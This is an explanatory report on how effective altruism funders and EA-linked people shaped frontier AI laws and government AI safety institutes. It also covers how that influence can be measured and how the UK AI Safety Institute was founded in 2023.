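# The influence of effective altruism on frontier AI laws and government AI safety institutes

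## Effective altruism, its funders and the rules at issue

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and one of its main causes is preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2021, people in the movement or funded by its grants have pressed governments to test the most capable AI systems and regulate the companies that build them. Some advised on or campaigned for rules and public bodies that exist today, and some staffed those bodies. How much difference they made is disputed, as are the drawbacks of their influence. By September 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking the movement by name.

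### How a charity movement came to AI

Effective altruism first focused on poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, as Forlini recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). In the United States, two former hedge-fund employees had already set up GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. Bed nets against malaria did well by that measure and still do.

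Effective altruists soon began ranking whole causes as they had ranked charities. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes the usual criteria: how large a problem is, whether more effort would help, and how little other donors already spend on it. AI risk ranked very high on the third criterion because almost nobody funded work on it in the early 2010s. It also ranked high on size for those who accepted longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh far more in today's decisions than it does. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives if only the 8 billion people now alive count. Counting a trillion future people as well adds another million, which makes the benefits of giving out bed nets look small in comparison.

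It is unclear whether anyone can know that a grant cuts the risk by one in a million. One person interviewed by Taillandier and her colleagues called such expected values "kind of like magic numbers". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the movement, had reservations about putting extinction risk ahead of poverty. A researcher at the movement's largest funder described a disconnect between EA's leaders and its rank and file.

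That funder is Open Philanthropy, and its change of mind mattered more than any philosophical argument because it had the money. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that warned of hostile AI. He agreed with many of the group's views, but he knew little about AI himself, and few of the people he expected to know more had endorsed its work. He reversed himself in 2015, after the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. According to Taillandier and colleagues, he now thought that no established field had the relevant expertise, so there was nobody to defer to. Open Philanthropy reached this view through what it called a "shallow investigation", mostly informal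 conversations. People have argued ever since about whether this was foresight or outsiders appointing themselves experts.

Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a decade or two can worry about them without being a longtermist, for the sake of people already alive. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, came from global health and was sceptical of the funder's AI work for years. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he attributes his change of view to the speed of AI progress, which kept exceeding his expectations.

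This led to policy, and not just to research grants, because research alone can't make companies act on its findings. If a scientist finds a reliable way to check whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, a company still has to run the check and hold back a product that fails it while competitors go on selling theirs. People who take that problem seriously tend to want an outsider to do the testing, or a law that binds all the competitors at once. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Berger gave a short version of this argument in a September 2026 interview, saying that philanthropy can build guardrails faster than government can and that, as for the labs, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

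Rich donors from the technology industry tried to reach elites first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over about ten years they put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading influential institutions that AI could end in catastrophe, and that people who entered the field through this funding went on to jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Efforts to persuade the general public, such as YouTube videos, came much later.

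Technical and policy funding overlap in practice. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do, and Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, says that the US and UK governments were using some of them. A training programme for safety researchers, now called MATS, began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and five fellows in its first cohort. It now takes around 100 scholars at a time, and Coefficient Giving says the programme's alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Coefficient Giving is describing its own grantee and gives no headcount, but the example shows how research grants can train people who later work for government.

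### Who pays, and how much

Most of the money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy recommends where the money goes. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it now advises other donors too. TNW puts Coefficient Giving's total giving since 2014 at about $7 billion.

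Much of that money is not for AI. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's global health programmes for 2027 and 2028, which brought its commitments to them to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 (Reid 2026). The best available figure for its AI safety funding is about $400 million in 2025, across 226 grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that counts only the grants Coefficient Giving lists publicly. That would be somewhat under two-fifths of the more than $1 billion the organisation directed that year.

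It is harder to tell how much of the $400 million went to policy, because the public categories mix policy with training, forecasting and general field-building. Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Subtracting the 2025 figure from the total leaves roughly $240 million for everything else, including policy. Because the two figures come from different counts, this is only a rough upper limit on publicly disclosed grants for policy.

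Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance mentions typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, but some grants are larger. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records $11.5 million over two years to the think tank of that name. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, whose president put it into a centre on technology and security policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that the organisation had hired Watney in July 2026 as the first person in that role, to oversee its work on US AI policy and its government relations.

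The funder bulletin's forecast of $1 billion in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026 looks too high. Berger's figure for the whole organisation is $2 billion, half of it for GiveWell's charities, so $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for farm animals, pandemics or housing. In March he also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing donor. His Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2019, gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. He is much more open than Coefficient Giving about wanting to restrain the technology. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities.

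The FTX Future Fund was a third big source of funding for most of 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the fund that February, and within months it had committed well over $100 million to AI safety and other longtermist causes. In November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and the money stopped. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the movement is still associated with him.

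Fortune (2025) reports a larger estimate from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who maps what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem. She estimates that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin have together put in more than $1 billion. That is plausible as a total for all work on existential risk from AI, but much of the money paid for research rather than lobbying.

The next wave of funding may come from the AI industry. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz moved a stake in the AI company Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to grow in expectation of the money.

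### Frontier models, FLOP thresholds and safety institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Lawmakers cannot write "the most capable" into a statute and leave it there, because a company has to know whether the law covers it. So they have mostly used a FLOP threshold, a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. (FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication.)

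A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For today's language models it is roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below the line of 10^26 in California's law.

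A threshold based on training computation is attractive because more computation has generally meant more capability, the figure is available before anyone can test the finished model, and training on this scale costs so much that students and small firms fall outside the rule. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and developers can add capability after the main training run, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the models it was meant to cover.

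The alternative is to test for capability directly, which the US government has begun to try. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an executive order under which security agencies build a classified test of cyberattack skills. Models that meet the test's threshold count as "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they first release such a model to trusted partners. This approach gets closer to the actual risk, but because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

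A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. If its staff find that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, they can tell the company and warn ministers. They cannot fine the company or stop the release, and they generally see a model before release only if the developer agrees. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties without the company's consent. The number of new institutes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI companies have to change.

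### The five cases

Britain's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at its Bletchley Park summit on AI risk. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year with £100 million, and it tests leading companies' models before and after release.

The same week, the Biden administration announced a US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. It staffed the institute during 2024. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it, dropping the word "safety".

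California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and would have exposed them to lawsuits if they caused grave harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

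The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of these models must document them. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test for that risk and reduce it. The Act is the only one of the five cases that gives a regulator power over developers across a continent.

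### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses, ending the Future Fund; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute; the US announces its own |
| May 2024 | EU governments give the AI Act final approval |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
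| February 2025 | Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| August 2025 | The EU's general-purpose AI rules start to apply; investors and an OpenAI founder back Leading the Future, a super PAC against AI regulation, with over $100 million |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
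| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| September 2026 | Trump administration officials attack EA by name |
| October 2026 | Leading the Future reports no new donations for the quarter, while committees favouring AI safety rules gain ground |

The October entry comes from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

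Laws and institutes appeared after EA money arrived, and so did a well-funded opposition. The order of events does not show who deserves credit for the laws and institutes or blame for the opposition. ChatGPT alone would have put AI on every government's agenda, and companies facing new costs would have objected whoever proposed the rules. Even Berger, who had good reason to defend the record, wondered in March 2025 whether "avoidable oversteps" by safety advocates had fed the backlash, and said it was hard to tell how much of the opposition would have arisen anyway. The open questions are what EA-linked people changed and how much political opposition they provoked.

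## How to judge who is EA-linked and what they changed

A claim that effective altruists got a law passed can be wrong in several ways. The people behind the law may not have been effective altruists in any useful sense, they may have changed only one clause, or the law might have passed without them. Even if it would not have, other people usually deserve some of the credit. The same checks apply to claims that effective altruists caused the backlash.

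### What counts as a tie

"EA-linked" can mean that a person or group took money from an EA funder, worked for EA organisations, identifies with the movement, or merely shares its worry about an AI catastrophe.

Funding is the easiest tie to document. A grant shows the funder thought the work worth paying for, and a large grant may mean the work would not have happened without it. But treating a grant as proof of control is probably the most common mistake in this debate. Showing control requires further evidence, such as a condition in the grant agreement, a board seat, or a threat to withdraw funding that changed what the group did. The grant's date and its share of the group's budget also matter.

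Career history is a better guide to what somebody believes. A person who spent five years at Open Philanthropy has probably absorbed its view of which risks matter, and still knows whom to call for advice after leaving. That doesn't mean they take instructions from anyone there, and some people fall out with movements and former employers.

When people say they are effective altruists, they should generally be believed. Denials are harder to interpret. Some are true, but the label has been a political liability since Bankman-Fried's conviction, and many people who once used it now just say that they work on AI safety.

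Worrying about extinction from AI barely ties a person to EA. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The center's list of signatories includes Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI later opposed SB 1047. A definition of "EA-linked" that includes all of them covers people on both sides of the fight over that bill.

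### Eight hard cases

**The Future of Life Institute** denies any affiliation with EA or longtermism in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Its accounts mostly support the denial. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists about $1.9 million in grants from Open Philanthropy as of 2022, and another $500,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 alone, according to its *Finances*, and is funded largely by a gift Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. It says Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from AI companies.

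Tallinn is the institute's main link to EA. He has sat on its board since it was founded and is now one of five directors, so in this case a donor does have a vote on policy. The staff have mixed backgrounds. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* lists a policy director who came from the Dutch diplomatic service and an EU researcher who had worked for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on extinction risks. The institute can fairly be described as linked to Tallinn, but calling it an arm of Open Philanthropy is misleading.

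**The Center for AI Safety** has a much stronger funding tie. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) adds $1.43 million in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and research prizes, and Good Ventures lists another $4.03 million for general support that April. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) describes the last payment, $1.87 million in October 2023, as about a year of operating money. The four grants total roughly $12.5 million in twelve months. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went through an EA career programme as a student but has told reporters that he is not an effective altruist.

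The exit grant makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy controlled the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding the center before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, although its money was probably still covering salaries while the center's lobbying arm campaigned for the bill. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, also lists $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024, the year OpenAI opposed SB 1047. A grant from either donor does not show that the donor ran the center, though a donor that supplies most of the budget has more chance to be heard.

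Three more groups co-sponsored California AI bills, meaning they formally backed the bills and helped to draft and promote them. **Encode** began in 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then a teenager, campaigned against a ballot measure to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. That isn't an EA cause. A career tie came later, when Nathan Calvin moved to Encode from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. His move is evidence about one senior employee, not about who funds Encode or what its other staff believe.

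**Secure AI Project** has a very strong career tie to EA. Its co-founder Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy and then ran the FTX Future Fund until FTX collapsed. The group presents itself as an AI policy organisation, but Beckstead's career would make it EA-linked even if it had never received an EA grant.

**Economic Security California Action** belongs to a network that campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies. Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, helped to start that network, so a careless reader of donor lists could confuse his cause with Moskovitz's. The group worked with EA-linked organisations on AI bills, so it is an ally, but counting allies as members would overstate the movement's influence and ignore the group's own reasons for wanting the bills.

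**Yoshua Bengio**, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, has taken EA money. Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to his Montreal institute in 2017 and was among the early backers of LawZero, the safety nonprofit he launched in 2025. But he made his career in universities and had his scientific reputation before this funding, so it's unlikely that ministers listened to him because of a grant.

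**Ian Hogarth**, who chaired the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, is linked to EA mainly by a shared worry about AI. He came from technology start-ups and investing, and in 2023 he published an essay that urged slowing the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, which is a stronger reason to question his independence than the ideas he shares with EA.

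**Anthropic** is the hardest of the eight to judge. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* names the three people who embodied a new, EA-influenced approach to AI safety from 2015: Holden Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, Moskovitz invested, and Bankman-Fried's firms put in $500 million in 2022. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and she told *Wired* that year that she doesn't identify with the EA label.

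The funding and career ties remain despite her denial. Anthropic is also a very large company that sells AI models, counts Amazon and Google among its investors, and has commercial reasons to favor some rules over others. Its support for a bill therefore can't automatically be counted as EA influence.

### Agreement without orders

Grants and job histories don't capture the influence of shared ideas. People who have read the same forums, taken the same career advice and argued over the same forecasts for years will often recommend the same policy without being told to. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) defines this as a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy project.

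In a 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety. They studied how the community recruits people and produces knowledge through online forums, career advising, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. (Open Philanthropy, for example, funded the Center for AI Safety's fellowship and prizes.) According to the summary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, members' spread through industry, academia and policy organisations guarantees them a continuing say in debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the study as showing that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a policy influence out of proportion to its size, and risks becoming a monoculture.

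This account is better than the cruder conspiracy stories because it explains how people can work toward the same ends without anyone directing them. It also makes the critics' case more serious, because if everyone advising a minister learned the subject in the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But a study of a community's habits can't show that any particular law would have been different without that community.

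Belfield's paper helps with where to look. It takes from earlier research five conditions under which expert communities persuade governments:

- the issue is uncertain and politically prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers;
- the field has respected data, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions;
- the decision is at an early or technical stage;
- the experts are credible and more united than their rivals.

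Belfield thought in 2020 that all five favoured AI researchers, a much wider group than effective altruists, but expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became more political. If that is right, EA-linked people should have had more effect on the design of a new testing body than on a contested legislative vote.

### What they might have changed

The claim that someone "influenced the law" is too vague to check. They may have put the subject on the agenda, supplied the text, filled the jobs, changed votes or shaped the enforcement, and success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A think tank that persuades a minister to worry about AI-designed pathogens has changed the agenda even if civil servants write all the text. A lobbyist who gets a threshold raised from 10^25 to 10^26 operations has changed one number in the text, and may have exempted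 most of the companies that were covered.

Researchers can easily miss influence that came before the stage they study. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives the example of a directive that passes with hardly any lobbying. A researcher might conclude that interest groups had no effect, when they may have had no need to lobby because they had already shaped the proposal before the European Commission published it. Influence through staffing is also easy to miss, since an official who already agrees with a group doesn't need persuading.

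Issues also differ in importance. Dür points out that a group can lose on 80% of the issues in a bill and still win everything it cared about. For the AI laws, this means asking what each advocate wanted most before counting the amendments they won.

### Three ways to test for influence

The simplest way to find out who had influence is to ask people, and political scientists call the result attributed influence. It covers every channel, including private conversations that left no record. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) gives a typical example, describing a discussion in which participants counted the growing number of safety institutes and AI summits among the AI safety community's successes. This is evidence of the community's reputation, but it doesn't separate the EA-linked part from the rest or show what governments would have done after ChatGPT anyway.

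A group's reputation is an unreliable guide to its influence because both the group and its opponents have reasons to misstate its power. Advocates may exaggerate their success to impress donors and members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. Opponents may exaggerate a group's power to create a public backlash against it, a tactic Dür described before anyone used it against effective altruists. He found nongovernmental organisations and business lobbyists complaining about each other's power over European trade policy. So a funder's claim that its grantees won a law and a White House official's claim that the same grantees run a secret network are both leads to follow up.

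Process tracing means following the chain from a group's aims, through its meetings and drafts, to the decision. Dür's example is a study that credited an association of European industrialists with helping to pass the Single European Act of 1986. The study showed that the group had access to leaders, that its ideas appeared in the decisions, and that the timing fitted. The method's weakness is missing evidence, since much lobbying happens in private and a researcher who can't document a meeting may wrongly conclude that it never took place. Interviews can fill the gap, but interviewees forget things, and some have an interest in a particular version of events.

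The third method, preference attainment, ignores the process and compares what a group wanted with what it got. Anyone can do this with public consultation responses and the final text. But a group may get what it wanted because a stronger ally wanted the same thing, or because the public did. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) examines this problem directly by surveying interest-group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of organisations that hardly lobbied.

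Measured success also depends on what the final law is compared with. Suppose 0 is no regulation, 10 is an advocate's ideal law, and the final law comes out at 4. The law is six points short of the advocate's ideal but four points better than no law. If the realistic alternative was a stricter bill at 8, the outcome was also four points better for companies that wanted 0. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that assessments of success change depending on whether researchers account for what happens if no law passes.

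These methods can support opposite conclusions about the same groups. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi's *Lobbying Influence* (2021) applied self-assessment, reputation among peers and preference attainment to the same population, using a survey of 312 Swiss energy-policy stakeholders and their consultation submissions. Groups with bigger political budgets were more influential according to both themselves and their peers, but they did worse on preference attainment.

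Dür advises combining methods, since process tracing tends to miss influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. He admits that there is no rule for what to do when their results conflict. This report has to rely mainly on process tracing because it has only five institutions and laws to explain, too few for chance matches between wishes and outcomes to average out.

### Evidence a claim must pass and evidence that nearly proves it

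*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out the standard tests for telling strong clues from weak ones in process tracing. A true claim has to pass a hoop test. If a group wrote a clause, for example, it must have been in contact with the drafters, directly or through somebody else, before the clause appeared. Failing eliminates the claim, but passing doesn't prove much, because dozens of other groups may have been in contact too. A smoking-gun test is one that strongly supports a claim if passed, though a true claim can easily fail it. An email containing the exact clause, sent before the first draft, with a reply from the bill's author accepting it, would nearly settle the matter. Not finding one would weaken the claim only a little, since there is no such email for most true claims.

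Later researchers have turned these tests into matters of degree using Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The following figures are invented, and start from a 50% belief that the group wrote the clause.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if a proper search fails |
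|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contact with the drafters (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Earlier email with the clause and an acceptance (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Most published evidence about EA influence is of the first kind. A grant, a meeting or a former colleague in the right office shows only that influence was possible. Critics often present a collection of such facts as proof of influence, and advocates do the same when they want credit. A single test that confirmed one explanation and ruled out the rest would be stronger evidence, but BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, notes that such evidence is rarely available.

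Evidence for one explanation isn't necessarily evidence against a rival one, because both can be true. For example, ChatGPT may have made ministers want to act, while EA-linked advisers affected what they did.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a bill passes if any two of three sponsors back it, and all three do. If any one sponsor had withdrawn, the other two would still have got it through, so each sponsor's marginal effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that sponsor, is zero. The three effects therefore add up to zero, even though the bill would have failed if none of the three had backed it.

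Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a different measure for such cases, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the sponsors joining one at a time, in every possible order, and give each the average of what it adds on arrival:

Shapley value = (sum of what the sponsor adds in each order) ÷ (number of orders)

Three sponsors can join a bill in six orders. In each order, the second sponsor to join gives the bill enough support to pass, and the first and third add nothing. Each sponsor comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 2 ÷ 6, or one third, of the credit. The three shares add up to full credit for the bill.

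If the bill had needed all three sponsors, removing any one would have made it fail. Each sponsor's marginal effect would then be one whole bill, so together they could claim three bills. Each sponsor's Shapley value would still be a third. Shapley values are therefore useful for preventing people from claiming the same success several times over, but only the marginal effect shows whether a particular group was necessary.

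The answer also depends on who counts as a separate player. If the bill also needs a governor's signature, the governor gets half the credit, because at least two sponsors have already joined before the governor in half of all orders. Each sponsor's share falls to a sixth. If there is no governor but the same funder controls two of the sponsors, so that they always act together, that pair can pass the bill alone. The third sponsor then adds nothing in any order, and the pair's share rises from two thirds to all of the credit. Treating a shared grant as control therefore makes the movement look more powerful in this calculation too.

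In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a useful job to fill and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Whoever gets the job has no marginal effect, because another applicant would have done the same work. Under Sempere's method, the organisation gets 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%. By that reasoning, whoever created a safety institute matters far more than whoever works there. But the example assumes that the applicants are interchangeable, and critics of EA-linked appointments object because they think other candidates would have had different priorities.

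The method has limits. It credits redundant effort, as the third sponsor's share shows, and it requires guessing what every possible combination of players would have achieved. *Shapley values*, an introductory post on the EA Forum, acknowledges that there is no mathematically correct way to assign credit. Exact fractions would be falsely precise for actual laws. It is more useful to list everyone whose help a law needed before giving any of them the credit.

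Advocates often make a law more likely or bring it forward, so laws rarely divide into ones that advocates caused and ones that would have happened anyway. Suppose a campaign gets a law into force at the start of 2026. Without the campaign, there was a 50% chance of the same law taking effect two years later and a 50% chance of no law at all. With the campaign, the law is in force for all ten years to the end of 2035. Without it, the law would have been in force for an average of four years (half of eight). The campaign therefore added six years of law on average, and credit for that is shared among everyone who made the campaign work.

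If the later law had been 90% likely, the alternative would have been worth 7.2 years and the campaign's effect would shrink to 2.8. Two people can agree on every meeting, grant and draft and still disagree by a factor of two about influence, because they disagree about what politicians would have done on their own. Campos and Schiff describe a similar dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money sped up a dangerous race, while defenders say OpenAI would have raised it elsewhere and that the grant bought some say over safety.

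Counting every year equally is also a simplification. A two-year delay matters little for a rule about paperwork, but it could matter a great deal for a rule about testing AI models if the most dangerous ones arrive during those two years.

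## The founding of the UK AI Safety Institute

Britain's institute is the earliest of the five cases and the one where EA-linked people had the most room to act, because a few advisers and officials set it up within months without needing a new law. In March 2023 the government still wanted to regulate AI lightly. Its white paper that month listed five principles, such as safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. By 2 November it had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI and opened a state body to test for them.

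### From white paper to institute

The government announced the funding before most of the people whom critics later blamed for it were involved. Ministers announced an initial £100 million on 24 April 2023 (the AI Now Institute's date for the press release) for a taskforce to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI. This was largely industrial policy. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in large language models and to use the models in public services. They modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought the country's Covid vaccines.

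A month later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) places the meeting six months after the release of ChatGPT. The joint statement afterwards included "existential threats" among the risks discussed, a subject the white paper had covered only briefly. Of the three company heads, only Amodei had close ties to EA. Ministers had already announced the £100 million, but the meeting may help explain why they changed what the money was for.

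In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit and said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He also said the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had warned of "God-like AI" that spring, as the taskforce's chair. He later wrote that when he arrived, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Under Hogarth the taskforce became a research team that tested models for dangerous capabilities.

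Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, advised on setting up the taskforce and then prepared the summit with the diplomat Jonathan Black. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The leading companies and a smaller group of governments agreed to cooperate on testing new models. Britain also commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science.

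The institute launched on the second day was largely a continuation of the taskforce, with the same chair and advisory board, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Senior figures at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed it in the announcement. They risked little by doing so, because the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

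### Who had a tie to effective altruism

| Person or group | Role in 2023 | Tie to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | None apparent |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's adviser on AI | None apparent; he came from Conservative politics and a consumer start-up |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce, then of the institute | Shared worry about AI; had invested in Anthropic |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's summit representative; vice-chair of the advisory board | None apparent; business ties to DeepMind's founders |
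| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Career, funding and self-description |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board; chair of the scientific report | Past grant to his institute; shared worry |
| Three national security officials and a senior doctor | Advisory board | None apparent |
| Ollie Ilott | Director; a civil servant from Sunak's private office | None apparent |
| Jade Leung | Joined from OpenAI in October | Career: helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an EA-funded research group |
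| Early researchers | Built and ran the first tests | Some had worked at groups with EA funding |

Ties to effective altruism were closer at lower levels of the hierarchy. Nobody who could commit public money had an evident EA background, but some of the people who advised on the testing or carried it out had a strong one.

Christiano's connection was the strongest. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reports that he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with Holden Karnofsky when the funder gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which was also one of the government's technical partners. A board member whose organisation works with the government has an interest in which partners the government chooses, whatever his philosophy.

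The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, drew attention to the money that Hassabis and his fellow DeepMind founder Mustafa Suleyman had put into Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. The investment is a reason to ask whether an AI company had too much access to Downing Street, but it is not evidence of EA influence. Critics at the time often treated the two complaints as one.

The taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, listed DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as places where its researchers had gained experience. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three. It was Redwood's main funder, and its grant started the Berkeley centre in 2016. Having worked at the Berkeley centre is weaker evidence of EA views than having worked at Redwood, because the centre belongs to a large public university and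 its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

### Politico's investigation

Politico published the best-known account of this network, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", in September 2023. The article connected Sunak's change of emphasis to advisers and organisations with EA links, and reported critics' fears that speculative dangers were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Byline Times and The Citizens both drew on it in the weeks before the summit.

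Most of the connections were real and checkable, but none of these accounts identified a decision that would have gone differently without an EA-linked adviser. They showed that influence was possible, and in Christiano's case likely, which is roughly what a hoop test can show.

The government did little to answer the complaint about who had been hired. When Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the department did not respond. The government did answer the complaint about scope, at least on paper. It announced in November that the institute would study everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to losing control of AI altogether. In the founding paper, ministers also admitted that the existence of some of the risks was "more contentious and polarising" than that of others.

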